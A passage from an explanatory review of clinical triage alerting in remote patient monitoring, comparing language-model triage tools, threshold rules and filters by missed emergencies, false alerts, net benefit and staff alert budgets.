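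Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same case descriptions to six other models. With the original instructions, the models undertriaged in 17% of their responses to emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages, the rate was 50% with free-text answers and 21% with one-letter answers. Every undertriaged free-text answer placed the patient at the 24-to-48-hour level. These answers typically told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, which the scoring could not capture.

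A physician who audited the answers also doubted that the asthma case had to be an emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. If that is right, most of ChatGPT Health's misses were defensible advice. But the auditor co-wrote the paper, while the three physicians who set the original grades agreed closely and cited clinical guidelines. The 52% is therefore a weak estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general, but it shows that one widely used product could miss them.

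Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health's main problem was its threshold for sending patients to the emergency department. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care. The models' AUROCs were between 0.95 and 0.99, so even GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, ranked the patients well. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. The other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

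Yamin and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. This supports their argument that an unstated preference caused much of the undertriage. The preference does not explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false alarm rate. The researchers could not rerun ChatGPT Health, and their main result rests on the same four emergency descriptions.

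Reassuring remarks can also lower a rating. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added statements to borderline cases, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious, the share of recommendations that shifted rose from 3% to 13%, mostly towards less urgent care. A reassuring note in a patient's record might affect Sentinel in the same way, though in one case it did not. Sentinel rated an oxygen level of 87% during an exercise session as urgent, as did all three reviewers, even though a clinician had described the session as within acceptable limits.

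Smaller models can miss many more emergencies than larger ones. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Llama 3.1 8B told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek referral that day instead of immediately, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B downgraded none. Switching to a smaller, cheaper model could therefore turn a system that over-escalates into one that misses emergencies.

### Does the direction come from the model, the prompt or the standard?

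The clearest evidence is that the balance of errors depends on the form of the answer. Linzmayer and colleagues had each model choose an urgency level for every case, then answer the same case in ordinary conversation, where a separate model inferred the urgency of the advice. Averaged across the 12 models, overtriage was 18% and undertriage 12% when the models chose a level, compared with 5% and 24% in conversation. Every model overtriaged less and undertriaged more in conversation, where the models often began with mild advice and listed the warning signs for an emergency later. Sentinel has to choose a level, the format associated with more overtriage.

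Longer reasoning may also push ratings up, though the evidence is thin. In a single run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, two Claude models were less accurate with extended reasoning than without it, mainly because they overtriaged patients who reported only symptoms. In the Greek study, GPT-5's reasoning version skewed more towards higher urgency than the instant version but agreed better with physicians overall. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with human triage in all five models tested on 9,368 emergency cases.

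Models make different errors even when the cases and instructions are identical. In *AcuityBench*, most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors overstated urgency, while most of GPT-5-mini's understated it. Yamin and colleagues found that each model's default balance between over-escalating and missing emergencies also changed with its reasoning setting, so a team cannot assume that an update will preserve that balance. A team also cannot rely on instructions to set it precisely, since the Claude models moved in the requested direction but by less than the researchers asked.

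Whether a system appears to over-escalate or to miss emergencies can depend on the reference standard, even when its ratings stay the same. Sentinel had more false alerts than missed readings when a majority of clinicians decided which readings were actionable, but more missed readings than false alerts when one reviewer's vote was enough. Human triage can also underestimate urgency. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a study of 1,505 children, nurses undertriaged 34.5% according to the text, or 27% according to the paper's table of counts. A model scored against those nurses would often appear to overtriage when it was right.

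### Do newer models over-escalate less?

The best recent models make fewer overtriage and undertriage errors, but they do not consistently lean less towards escalation. In *AcuityBench*, the older open models Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B overtriaged 31% and 27% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 overtriaged 8%. But GPT-5.4 overtriaged more than the older GPT-4.1 (14% against 8%) and undertriaged less (9% against 15%). Since their overall accuracy was almost the same, GPT-5.4 seems to have a lower threshold for escalating.

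The 2024 results do not answer the question, because researchers tested GPT-4 on different patients, with different instructions and standards. The low overtriage rates in the respiratory study, 5% to 7%, may be due to easier questions or to accepting more than one triage level for some answers. Two of the three models it tested undertriaged more often than they overtriaged.

All of these studies used patients' descriptions or emergency records, so their error rates may not apply to home readings. Kim and colleagues plan to run Sentinel with other language models. If they keep the readings, instructions and reference standard the same, they could measure how much of Sentinel's overtriage comes from Claude Opus 4.6.

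## Can alert volume be cut without missing emergencies?

Changing the language model can reduce false alerts, but programmes have also used simpler methods, some of which need no AI. Raising an alert limit can immediately halve the number of alerts, but it usually causes some actionable readings to be missed. Better sensors, or a second check on doubtful alerts, may remove false alerts without this loss. Only studies that count missed emergencies as well as alerts can show whether a method achieves this, and many count only alerts.

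### Closing alerts automatically and grouping the rest

In the Rotterdam hypertension programme that van Steenkiste and colleagues examined, 174 users sent 30,184 measurements in a year, which led to 17,293 alerts. Simple alerts meant one measurement had crossed a limit. Complex alerts, which clinicians used to decide on drug changes, meant a series or combination of measurements was off target. Missed measurements also triggered alerts.

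The monitoring platform closed 13,647 of the alerts (79%) without a nurse, following workflows that clinicians had set up. Of these, 11,769 concerned late or missing measurements, which pile up quickly when users have to measure four times a day. Few programmes would ask a nurse to read those one by one, so the platform probably saved less nursing work than the 79% figure implies.

Closing alerts about missing data carries some risk, since a patient who stops measuring may be getting worse, as Haynes and colleagues suspected in BEAT-HF. The platform did pass 277 of these alerts to the nurses, who contacted inactive users.

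The nurses grouped each user's alerts by day, so the 3,646 alerts they handled by hand took 2,101 actions, 42% fewer. Grouping removes no alerts, so its main risk is delay. The nurses worked office hours and combined weekend alerts into one action on Monday, which is reasonable for most raised blood pressures but not for a reading that needs a response within the hour.

Of the 2,101 actions, 1,626 (77%) were administrative, meaning the nurse closed the alerts without any consequence for the patient. The other 475 were phone calls or messages, and 150 of those changed the patient's treatment. Van Steenkiste and colleagues estimate the workload at 6.2 minutes per user per month, assuming five minutes for an administrative action and ten for a clinical one. That figure appears to spread the work over 12 months, although the average user took part for only 207 days. The workload comes to about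 11 minutes per user for each month of actual use.

### Raising the limits

Van Steenkiste and colleagues then calculated how many simple blood pressure alerts would remain if the limits were higher. The last column below, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's percentages to the remaining alerts because the paper's own counts of acted-on alerts cannot be right. At a diastolic limit of 115, for example, the count is higher than before the change. This method also reproduces the paper's estimates of time saved.

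| Change of limit (mm Hg) | Alerts removed | Alerts removed that had led to a call or message |
|---|---|---|
| Diastolic, 105 to 110 | 481 of 1,023 (47%) | About 118 of 297 (40%) |
| Diastolic, 105 to 115 | 788 of 1,023 (77%) | About 203 of 297 (68%) |
| Systolic, 170 to 180 | 471 of 873 (54%) | About 124 of 253 (49%) |
| Systolic, 170 to 190 | 742 of 873 (85%) | About 205 of 253 (81%) |

Van Steenkiste and colleagues describe the clinical implications of the smaller changes as limited, because the share of alerts that needed clinical action would rise by only three or four percentage points. But that share leaves out the alerts that would be removed. Raising the systolic limit by 10 and the diastolic limit by 5 would remove half of all alerts, including about 44% of those that nurses had acted on.

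The loss to patients would probably be smaller than 44%. Nurses acted on 550 simple blood pressure alerts but took only 475 clinical actions in total, so several alerts often led to the same phone call. Complex alerts would also continue and would still identify users whose pressure stayed high. The users most at risk from the change are those with a single high reading, such as 175. The paper does not report how many phone calls depended on a simple alert alone.

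The estimated saving of 5,973 minutes a year, about 100 hours, is probably too high for a similar reason. It counts five or ten minutes for every alert, but removing one alert saves little time if the nurse still has to open the same user's record for another. Even so, a team near capacity might end up with a much shorter queue.

The calculation also assumes that alerts closed administratively had no clinical importance. Van Steenkiste and colleagues did not test this, because they extracted only alert and processing data. They write that the programme had seen no emergency admissions or major cardiovascular events, but that was under the old limits, so it doesn't show how many emergencies higher limits might miss.

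Making changes for individual users may be safer than raising the limits for everyone. The team reviewed the 25 users (15%) who caused more than half of the manual alerts and found a change to make for 13 of them. Three could have new limits, three needed more instruction in measuring, and seven left the programme for ordinary care because they lacked digital skills or could not keep to the schedule. Ending remote monitoring for those seven reduces the workload but does not make the alerts more accurate.

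### Alerting only when a value stays abnormal

Sigvardt and colleagues tested a filter that took account of how long an abnormal value lasted, using sensor data from their 98 patients in Copenhagen. An oxygen saturation of 92% or lower had to last an hour before it raised an alert, while one of 80% or lower had to last only a minute. Without a filter, the median patient had 74 alerts a day. Removing faulty signals reduced this to 67, and adding the duration rules reduced it to five.

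Three patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within 24 hours of its end. Filtering cut their alerts in the day before the event from 17, 22 and 34 to 0, 3 and 8, so one of them would have had no alert at all. But the unfiltered alerts would not have helped a nurse much either, since all three patients had fewer than the median patient's 74. Three events are too few to show whether the filter is safe, as Sigvardt and colleagues acknowledge.

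### Following trends instead of single weights

Changing the alert rule can sometimes reduce alerts and catch more deteriorations at the same time. *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* (Cuba Gyllensten, Crundall-Goode and colleagues, 2017), the simulation Sandys and colleagues cited, compared three rules on the same 91 people with heart failure. These patients had worn a measuring vest at home for an average of ten months.

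The simplest rule raised an alert when weight rose by 2 kg or more in three days. The second compared a short-term average of the patient's weight with a long-term one, and raised an alert when the gap was large enough. One heavy meal barely affects either average, but a steady gain separates them. The third used electrical resistance across the chest, the same kind of measurement as in DOT-HF. It added up the daily departures from the patient's moving average, so a small fall repeated over many days would eventually raise an alert.

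| Rule | Alerts | Decompensations preceded by an alert | Decompensations with an alert that clinicians would act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 kg in three days | 556 | 13% | 6% |
| Weight trend | 314 | 33% | 25% |
| Chest resistance trend | 287 | 60% | 27% |

The weight trend produced 44% fewer alerts than the simple rule and caught about two and a half times as many decompensations from the same scales. This is good evidence that the simple rule was wasteful. Doctors had made no treatment decisions from the data, so no alert looked false because treatment had prevented the decompensation. However, the sensitivities come from an earlier analysis with slightly different thresholds, so they do not match the alert counts exactly.

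Sixteen clinicians, mostly specialist nurses, then reviewed a selection of these alerts on a simulated workstation. Those reviewing alerts from the simple rule took an average of 149 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for those reviewing alerts from either trend rule. Both groups spent about half a minute on each alert, so the time saved came from having fewer alerts.

The last column of the table multiplies each rule's sensitivity by the share of its pre-decompensation alerts that seriously concerned clinicians. That share was 79% for the weight trend but only 47% for chest resistance. Chest resistance was more sensitive, but it lost nearly all that advantage once clinicians had to interpret the alerts. Only four clinicians reviewed each trend rule, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

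Even the better rules left about three-quarters of decompensations without a serious response. Trend rules can also miss long-standing problems, as the adaptive baseline did in Sentinel's test.

### HeartLogic: about one alert per patient per year

The HeartLogic index that Santini and colleagues tested in Italy combines several such trends into one number. Sensors in an implanted defibrillator record heart sounds, the chest's electrical resistance, breathing, night heart rate and activity. Each day the device calculates the index based on how far these have worsened from the patient's own baseline. An alert begins when the index reaches 16 and ends when it falls below 6.

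Later studies were larger. *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* (Llewellyn, Goode and colleagues, 2025) covered 212 monitored patients in Liverpool, and *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients* (Garcia, Gras and colleagues, 2025) covered 309 in France.

| Study | Alerts per patient-year | Heart failure admissions preceded by an alert |
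|---|---|---|
| Italy, 104 patients | 0.93 | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Liverpool, 212 patients | 0.95 | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| France, 309 patients | 1.33 | 16 of 24 (67%) |

BEAT-HF's patients crossed a threshold about 50 times as often. All three HeartLogic studies counted missed admissions, and the results suggest that the index misses a substantial minority of admissions. It detected all 15 in the Liverpool study, but with so few admissions, its true sensitivity could still be below 80%. MultiSENSE, the study that validated the algorithm, found a sensitivity of 70%, according to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*.

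One alert per year also understates the work. Alerts in Liverpool lasted 36 days on average, and the device sent its data again every week until the alert ended, so the 197 alerts led to 957 transmissions. Managing them took the team 257 hours in the year, and Llewellyn and colleagues estimate that 1,000 patients would need 0.57 full-time staff. At that rate, a vendor with 7,000 such patients would need about four full-time staff. But this would work only for people who already have the right implant, and most Medicare patients with a blood pressure cuff do not.

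The Liverpool team also reduced its workload by carrying alerts less than a week old over to the next weekly review, and 27 alerts ended before anyone needed to contact the patient. This delay is possible because the index gives early warning, with a median of 34 days between alert and event in MultiSENSE, but waiting a week after a very low oxygen reading would be dangerous.

Treatment after an early alert does not always prevent admission. In 14 of the 16 French admissions that followed an alert, clinicians had already changed the patient's drugs. None of the three studies had a control group, and employees of Boston Scientific, which makes the device, co-wrote the Italian and Liverpool papers. *Impact of Multisensor CIED-based Heart Failure Monitoring*, a 2025 review, found fewer heart failure admissions in pooled results for this kind of alert, but notes that randomised trials have not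 confirmed the reduction.

### Why HeartLogic's PPV can be 11% or 60%

MultiSENSE and the Italian study defined a correct alert differently, which explains most of the gap between their PPVs. Liverpool's 197 alerts show how much the definition affects PPV within one group of patients.

| An alert counts as correct if | Correct alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| A heart failure admission followed | At most 15 | 8% |
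| The patient had signs or symptoms of heart failure | 57 | 29% |
| The patient had any signs or symptoms, or the team took action | 101 | 51% |

The same calculation nearly eliminates the difference between MultiSENSE and the Italian study. In the Italian study, 11 admissions followed an alert, so at most 11 of its 100 alerts were correct by the strictest definition, compared with 11.3% in MultiSENSE. *Performance of a HeartLogicTM Based Care Path*, which used signs of impending fluid build-up as the target, reported that 71% of alerts were correct.

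Neither the strict nor the loose definition measures alert quality well. If a nurse phones after an alert and a higher diuretic dose keeps the patient out of hospital, the alert counts as false under the strict definition. MultiSENSE avoided this problem because its clinicians could not see the index. The loose definition is too generous, as in the Italian study. Staff workload is the same under either definition, at about one new alert per patient per year.

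### Machine-learned alarms and the alarms they lose

Machine learning raised far fewer alarms than staff-set thresholds in *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms*, the study of hospital care at home by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The early warning score raised the fewest. The machine-learning algorithm was unsupervised, so it learned without examples of patients who had got worse.

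The paper's rates imply that, for every 100 patients a day, changing from thresholds to machine learning would remove about 231 alarms that led to no change in treatment and about nine that did, or 25 useless alarms for each useful one. Changing from machine learning to the early warning score would remove another 54 useless alarms but lose 11 useful ones, a ratio of only about five to one. The first change may be worthwhile for an overloaded team, but the second seems hard to justify unless other alarms or routine checks would have found the same problems. Neither these counts nor the study's AUROCs show how many emergencies each method would miss at the setting a team actually used.

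A fairer comparison counts alarms with both systems set to about the same sensitivity. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* did this with intensive care patients. An early warning score of 7 or more had a sensitivity of 40% and produced 76 alarms a day per 100 beds. A machine-learning model set to a sensitivity of 42% produced about five. The model therefore reduced alarms about 17-fold without missing more cardiac arrests, although both systems had low sensitivity.

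### Adding a second check

A two-stage system first uses a sensitive rule to select possible emergencies, then a more careful check to remove false alerts. Let Se₁ and Sp₁ be the sensitivity and specificity of the first stage, and Se₂ and Sp₂ those of the second stage among the readings that reach it. If every alert has to pass both stages, then

Combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

Combined false positive rate = (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

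The earlier example system flags 9.5 of the 10 actionable readings among 1,000 a day, along with 99 of the others. If a second stage keeps 95% of the flagged actionable readings and removes 75% of the other alerts, nurses receive about 34 alerts a day instead of 108, and the PPV rises from 9% to 27%. But missed actionable readings nearly double, from 0.5 to about 1 a day. A second check can only lower overall sensitivity unless the first stage is made more sensitive to compensate.

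COMPOSER-LLM, a system for detecting sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments, cuts alert volume without missing emergencies. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that resembles many other illnesses. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) started with COMPOSER, an existing neural network that calculates a risk score every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. On its own, COMPOSER raised an alert at a score of 0.6.

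1. A score above 0.75 raises an alert immediately.
2. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 goes to a language model, which searches the doctors' notes for about 50 signs and symptoms.
3. A separate statistical calculator uses those findings to rank 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it.
4. The system raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

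| | Past records: COMPOSER alone | Past records: with second check | Live data: COMPOSER alone | Live data: with second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms a day in a 20-bed unit | 17.8 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 4.1 |

Shashikumar and colleagues reduced false alarms by about three-quarters with almost no loss of sensitivity. They counted missed cases and tested the system on live data, with notes that were sometimes incomplete. The design of the second check also mattered, as sensitivity fell to 34.4%, with a PPV of 35.1%, when they simply asked the language model whether the patient had sepsis.

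The results are probably better than they would be in use, because the study included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once. Patients with sepsis whose scores stayed lower were left out of the calculation. Even among the included patients with sepsis, the system missed nearly three in ten.

The scoring rule also favoured the second check. A patient with sepsis counted as detected if sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but a patient without it counted as a false alarm only if sepsis came first. The system raises an alert whenever sepsis is in the top five, so nurses would probably have seen more false alarms than the table shows if the system had not run silently during the test.

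Two physician authors reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those alarms might have been useful, but the review does not show whether any patients would have benefited from them.

The Scottish AI filter for implanted heart monitors is a second check already in routine use. Certain recordings, such as an irregular rhythm that lasts over an hour or an event that coincides with symptoms, always go to staff unfiltered. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* estimates that suppressing 1,007 alerts saved 185 to 218 hours of review a year. It did not assess what happened to patients whose alerts the filter suppressed. The monitors of 104 of the 445 patients also lost their connection at times, and a disconnected monitor sends no alerts.

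Manufacturers have tested such filters for missed events in other settings. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* cites studies in which the filters removed 41.6% to 72.6% of false alerts and kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true episodes of atrial fibrillation or a related fast rhythm. Filtering is easier there than in home triage because an expert can usually check the recording itself, while interpreting a weight or blood pressure requires the patient's history.

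Sentinel's published counts suggest roughly how a two-stage design might work with home readings. The fixed thresholds flagged 250 of the 467 readings and missed only two of the 104 actionable ones. If Sentinel had checked only those 250, it would have caught at least 90 actionable readings instead of 92, and the language model would have run about half as often. But nurses would still have received most of Sentinel's 144 alerts, and the 12 actionable readings that Sentinel missed would still have been missed. Letting the most extreme readings skip the language model, as COMPOSER-LLM does with its highest scores, might catch some of those 12.

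## How should a triage system be judged?

COMPOSER-LLM's second check was easy to judge because it removed about three-quarters of the false alarms and lost almost no sensitivity. Most changes to a triage system reduce either false alerts or missed patients but increase the other. A buyer then has to decide how many more false alerts to accept to catch one more patient, and whether the staff could answer all the alerts.

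### The price of an extra catch

In the test by Kim and colleagues, fixed thresholds caught 10 more actionable readings than Sentinel (102 against 92) but raised 96 more false alerts (148 against 52), or 9.6 more for each extra catch. If each alert took ten minutes to check, staff would spend about an hour and a half per extra catch on patients who needed no call.

The ten extra catches were all readings that needed contact within a day, not emergencies. Sentinel placed 23 of the 24 emergencies at the emergency level, and the paper's totals imply that it rated the other as urgent, so both systems raised an alert for all 24. Sentinel raised no alert for 12 urgent readings, but it placed 10 of them at the "monitor" level, and some of those patients would have sent another reading the next morning.

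The figure of 9.6 is also imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the difference of 10 catches is about 3 to 17, which corresponds to between 6 and 32 false alerts per extra catch.

The number of false alerts for each extra actionable reading caught rises steeply when actionable readings are rare. If 1% of readings were actionable, and each system kept its own sensitivity and specificity, the thresholds would catch about one more actionable reading per 1,000 readings and raise about 262 more false alerts. That is roughly 270 false alerts, or 45 hours of nursing time, per extra catch. A ratio measured in one group of patients therefore cannot be applied to a group where actionable readings are more or less common.

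### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both errors on one scale. Let TP be the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of readings. Let pt be the risk at which a review is just worth making. Then

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

The last fraction expresses false alerts in units of catches. A team that would review a reading with a 10% chance of being actionable accepts nine unneeded reviews for each useful one, so each false alert offsets a ninth of a catch. Yamin and colleagues used the same trade-off to find the threshold for an emergency rating.

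Two systems are equally good when their net benefits match. For the thresholds and Sentinel, writing w for pt/(1 − pt):

1. 102/467 − (148/467)w = 92/467 − (52/467)w
2. 10 = 96w, so w is 0.104
3. pt = w/(1 + w), which is 9.4%

Sentinel is better than the thresholds above 9.4% and worse below it. The table gives net benefit in catches per 1,000 readings, after subtracting a penalty for false alerts.

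| Risk at which a review is worth making | False alerts worth accepting per catch | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Alert on every reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 195 | 212 | 207 |
| 5% | 19 | 191 | 202 | 182 |
| 9.4% | 9.6 | 185 | 185 | 142 |
| 20% | 4 | 169 | 139 | 28 |

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit over a range of pt and compares each model with treating everybody and treating nobody. The comparison with treating everybody is useful here because a sensitive system can have a lower net benefit. If pt were below about 0.9%, reviewing every reading would have a higher net benefit than either system. The adaptive rule from the same test is not the best choice at any value of pt.

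Whether Sentinel or the thresholds are better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alert. If a miss is ten times as bad, the thresholds are better by less than one catch per 1,000 readings. If it is nine times as bad, Sentinel is better. Ten times seems low for a missed emergency, but it may be high for an urgent reading that a nurse could still pick up the next day, and all ten of the thresholds' extra catches were of that kind. Sentinel therefore looks like the better choice for most teams, especially where actionable readings are rarer than in the test. A team that values emergencies and urgent readings very differently should give each its own weight.

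### Setting an alert budget

Net benefit charges the same price for the first false alert of the day and the five-hundredth. That is wrong for a team near its limit, where each extra alert delays all the others. The team also needs a ceiling on alert volume, which it can calculate from staff time:

Alert budget = staff minutes × share of time in use ÷ minutes per alert

Suppose three nurses each have six hours a day for alerts, or 1,080 minutes in all. The team plans to fill only 75% of that time, because queues lengthen sharply as the nurses' time fills up. If each alert takes ten minutes, the team can plan for 81 alerts a day.

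The matching measure of accuracy is sensitivity at the alert budget, the share of actionable readings that staff would reach if they answered only as many alerts as the budget allows. The next table assumes 1,000 readings a day with the same mix as Sentinel's test, of which about 223 would be actionable, and that nurses take alerts in no particular order.

| Alerts the team can answer in a day | Actionable readings reached with Sentinel | Actionable readings reached with fixed thresholds |
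|---|---|---|
| 81 | 52 (23%) | 33 (15%) |
| 308 | 197 (88%) | 126 (56%) |
| 535 | 197 (88%) | 218 (98%) |

A team using the thresholds reaches more of the patients who need help only if it can answer more than about 480 alerts a day, which would take 18 nurses. With three nurses, it reaches fewer than it would with the other system, even though the thresholds have higher sensitivity.

Priority levels improve the result. If the three nurses started with Sentinel's emergency alerts, they would reach about 66 actionable readings, including 33 of the 51 emergencies. The thresholds gave every alert the same priority, so with those alerts the nurses would reach about eight emergencies. Even with Sentinel, they would leave 18 emergencies waiting, so three nurses are too few for patients this ill, whichever system they use.

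*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models the same problem mathematically. An algorithm flags people, which makes them more likely to request a service, and the service gives its limited places to requesters at random. In the paper's example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of making a request, or 60% if flagged. Flagging the 40 people with the highest need produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, ten stay empty, and it would be better to flag 60 people. If there are ten places, it is better to flag 30, because flagging more adds requests from people with less need, who take places from people with more.

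In that example, filling the empty places raises the total benefit by about 24%, while flagging 30 people instead of 40 raises it by only about 1%. But need is spread evenly among the 100 people in the example. In home monitoring, most readings require no action, so false alerts displace correct ones much more often.

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations based on data from a sepsis warning system at eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 beat one with 0.826 by up to 22.8% when each used its own best threshold. These are the largest simulated differences, so a real service might gain much less. Chan and colleagues also found that flagging just enough people to fill every place is often a mistake, because it brings in weaker cases. An alert budget is therefore a maximum, and a team has no reason to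 use all of it for its own sake.

### What an evaluation should report

Developers could report most of what a buyer needs in six numbers. The last column gives Sentinel's results from the published test, some of them calculated from the test's counts.

| Figure | Sentinel's test |
|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 patients a day | 49 (82 with fixed thresholds) |
| PPV at each level | Emergency alerts: 41% were emergencies and 82% were actionable. Urgent alerts: 52% were actionable |
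| Time from reading to response | Not measured, since nobody answered the alerts |
| Emergencies caught, with an interval | 23 of 24 at the emergency level (79% to 99.9%) |
| Results per patient | Not reported |
| Actionable readings among those with no alert | 12 of 323 |

An alert rate depends on which patients are counted. Sentinel's figure of 49 comes from 340 patients whose readings the researchers drew from a single weekday. It leaves out patients who sent nothing that day, so the rate per enrolled patient would be lower. For staffing, it is better to measure alerts per enrolled patient, on the busiest days as well as on average. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction (2020)* also recommends counting total alerts per patient or per day. If two models could prevent the same harm, it prefers the one that triggers fewer interventions.

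Response time should be measured from when the reading arrives to when somebody contacts the patient. A median alone can hide the slowest responses, as it did on the Philadelphia ward. The share of alerts that staff answered within the promised time is more informative than the median.

The confidence interval for missed emergencies matters because the counts are small. Based on Sentinel's result of 23 out of 24, a service with 1,000 emergencies a year might have one rated too low, or more than 200. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, a test needs at least 59 emergencies with no misses, or 93 with one. If one reading in 1,000 is an emergency, a test would need about 59,000 readings to include 59 emergencies.

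Results per reading can also mislead when some patients send many readings. If one patient has ten emergency readings, all flagged, and five other patients have one each, all missed, sensitivity is 67% per reading but only 17% per patient. Per-reading results can also understate performance, as when a system flags only the last of three bad readings in one morning and the nurse still phones in time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several readings from one patient are not independent, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow.

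Nurses normally see only the readings a live system flags, so checking readings with no alert is the only direct way to find what it misses. If a system leaves 850 readings a day without an alert, a nurse could grade a random 2% of them, or 17 readings, in about eight minutes at the pace of the slowest clinician in Sentinel's test. At Sentinel's sensitivity, with 1% of readings actionable, this daily check would find only about eight missed readings a year. A team would learn faster by sampling more heavily from the "monitor" level, where 11% of readings in Sentinel's test were actionable, compared with 1% of those rated "not an issue".

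### Who decides what was actionable?

All these figures depend on the reference standard. A vote by a panel of clinicians is quick and can cover readings that were not followed by an event, which makes it the most practical standard for PPV. But it measures agreement with clinicians, who may be hurried or wrong. Panel members should have no stake in the product, and the evaluation should report how often they were unanimous.

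A second review of disagreements can correct the panel's errors if, unlike Sentinel's, it is blinded and not limited to escalations. A blinded, balanced review of the Sentinel test would have covered all 143 disagreements and perhaps 60 agreed readings. At 28 seconds per reading, it would have taken each physician about an hour and a half.

Later outcomes, such as emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths, do not depend on anyone's opinion of a reading. They are most useful for finding missed emergencies, because a researcher can start from each event and look for an alert in the days before it. The HeartLogic studies showed that they are a poor test of false alerts, because an alert looks false if treatment prevents the admission. Many admissions also have causes that no home device measures, as in Tele-HF. A sound evaluation would use a panel to estimate PPV and outcomes to find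 missed emergencies.

### From silent trial to randomised trial

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out a sequence of tests for medical AI that resembles the phases of a drug trial. Developers first test the system on past data, as Sentinel's developers did. They then run a silent evaluation (the shadow mode that Atman Health plans to start with), a small live evaluation and a large comparative trial, followed by continued surveillance.

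A team should not go live if the silent trial produces more alerts than its alert budget allows. The silent trial also gives the fairest comparison between alerts and later outcomes, since nobody acts on the alerts.

A staged rollout, starting with one team of nurses, can measure what the silent trial cannot, including response times, how often nurses close alerts without acting, and whether either changes after some months. The team should decide beforehand what would stop the rollout, for example if one in ten emergency alerts waits longer than the promised hour. Nurses should keep checking some unflagged readings during this stage.

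Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better. The unit of randomisation matters more for triage software than for a drug. Suppose a trial assigns individual patients to the new system or the old one, and the same nurses answer alerts for both groups. If the new system sends too many alerts, patients in both groups wait longer. The trial would then find little difference between the groups even though the system had harmed everyone. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* suggests randomising which model triggers the intervention during each hospital stay. This compares the models' choice of patients well, but it can miss the effects of workload for the same reason. Randomising whole teams or clinics avoids this problem but requires more teams or clinics to take part.

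### Trauma care limits both errors

Trauma surgeons have long stated how much undertriage (missed patients) and overtriage (false alarms) they will tolerate. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (Lupton, Davis-O'Reilly and colleagues, 2023) gives the goals of the guidelines that ambulance crews use across North America as no more than 5% undertriage and between 25% and 35% overtriage. EMS1's *Updated trauma triage guidelines offer a chance to re-focus on trauma* attributes limits of under 5% undertriage and up to 35% overtriage to the American College of Surgeons. The limit on overtriage has tightened from the 50% that older sources allowed, while the limit on undertriage has stayed the same.

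Practice has often fallen far short of the College's targets. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of more than 93,000 adults who were first assessed at hospitals without trauma centres between 2001 and 2005. Undertriage was 69% and overtriage 53%. The researchers doubted that the targets were achievable, but the targets let them measure the gap.

If overtriage is the share of alerts that were false, neither system in Sentinel's test would meet both limits. Sentinel raised no alert for 11.5% of actionable readings, and 36% of its alerts were false. The thresholds missed 1.9% of actionable readings, but 59% of their alerts were false.

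Home monitoring can borrow trauma triage's practice of setting limits on missed patients and false alerts together and in advance, with the stricter limit on missed patients, but it should not simply copy the numbers. If 1% of readings are actionable, a system with 95% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% to keep false alerts down to 35% of all alerts. A false alert at home also uses far fewer resources than an unneeded trauma activation.

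### Alert burden in official guidance

No comparable limit exists for home monitoring, and the main guidance on medical AI says little about alert volume. Vasey and colleagues used a consensus process with 151 experts to write the DECIDE-AI checklist for studies of the first live use of such systems. None of its 17 AI-specific and 10 general items mentions the number of alerts. The closest items cover how often staff used the system, how often they disagreed with it, changes to their workflow, errors and error rates, and usability. A study could complete every item without reporting how many alerts a nurse received per shift.

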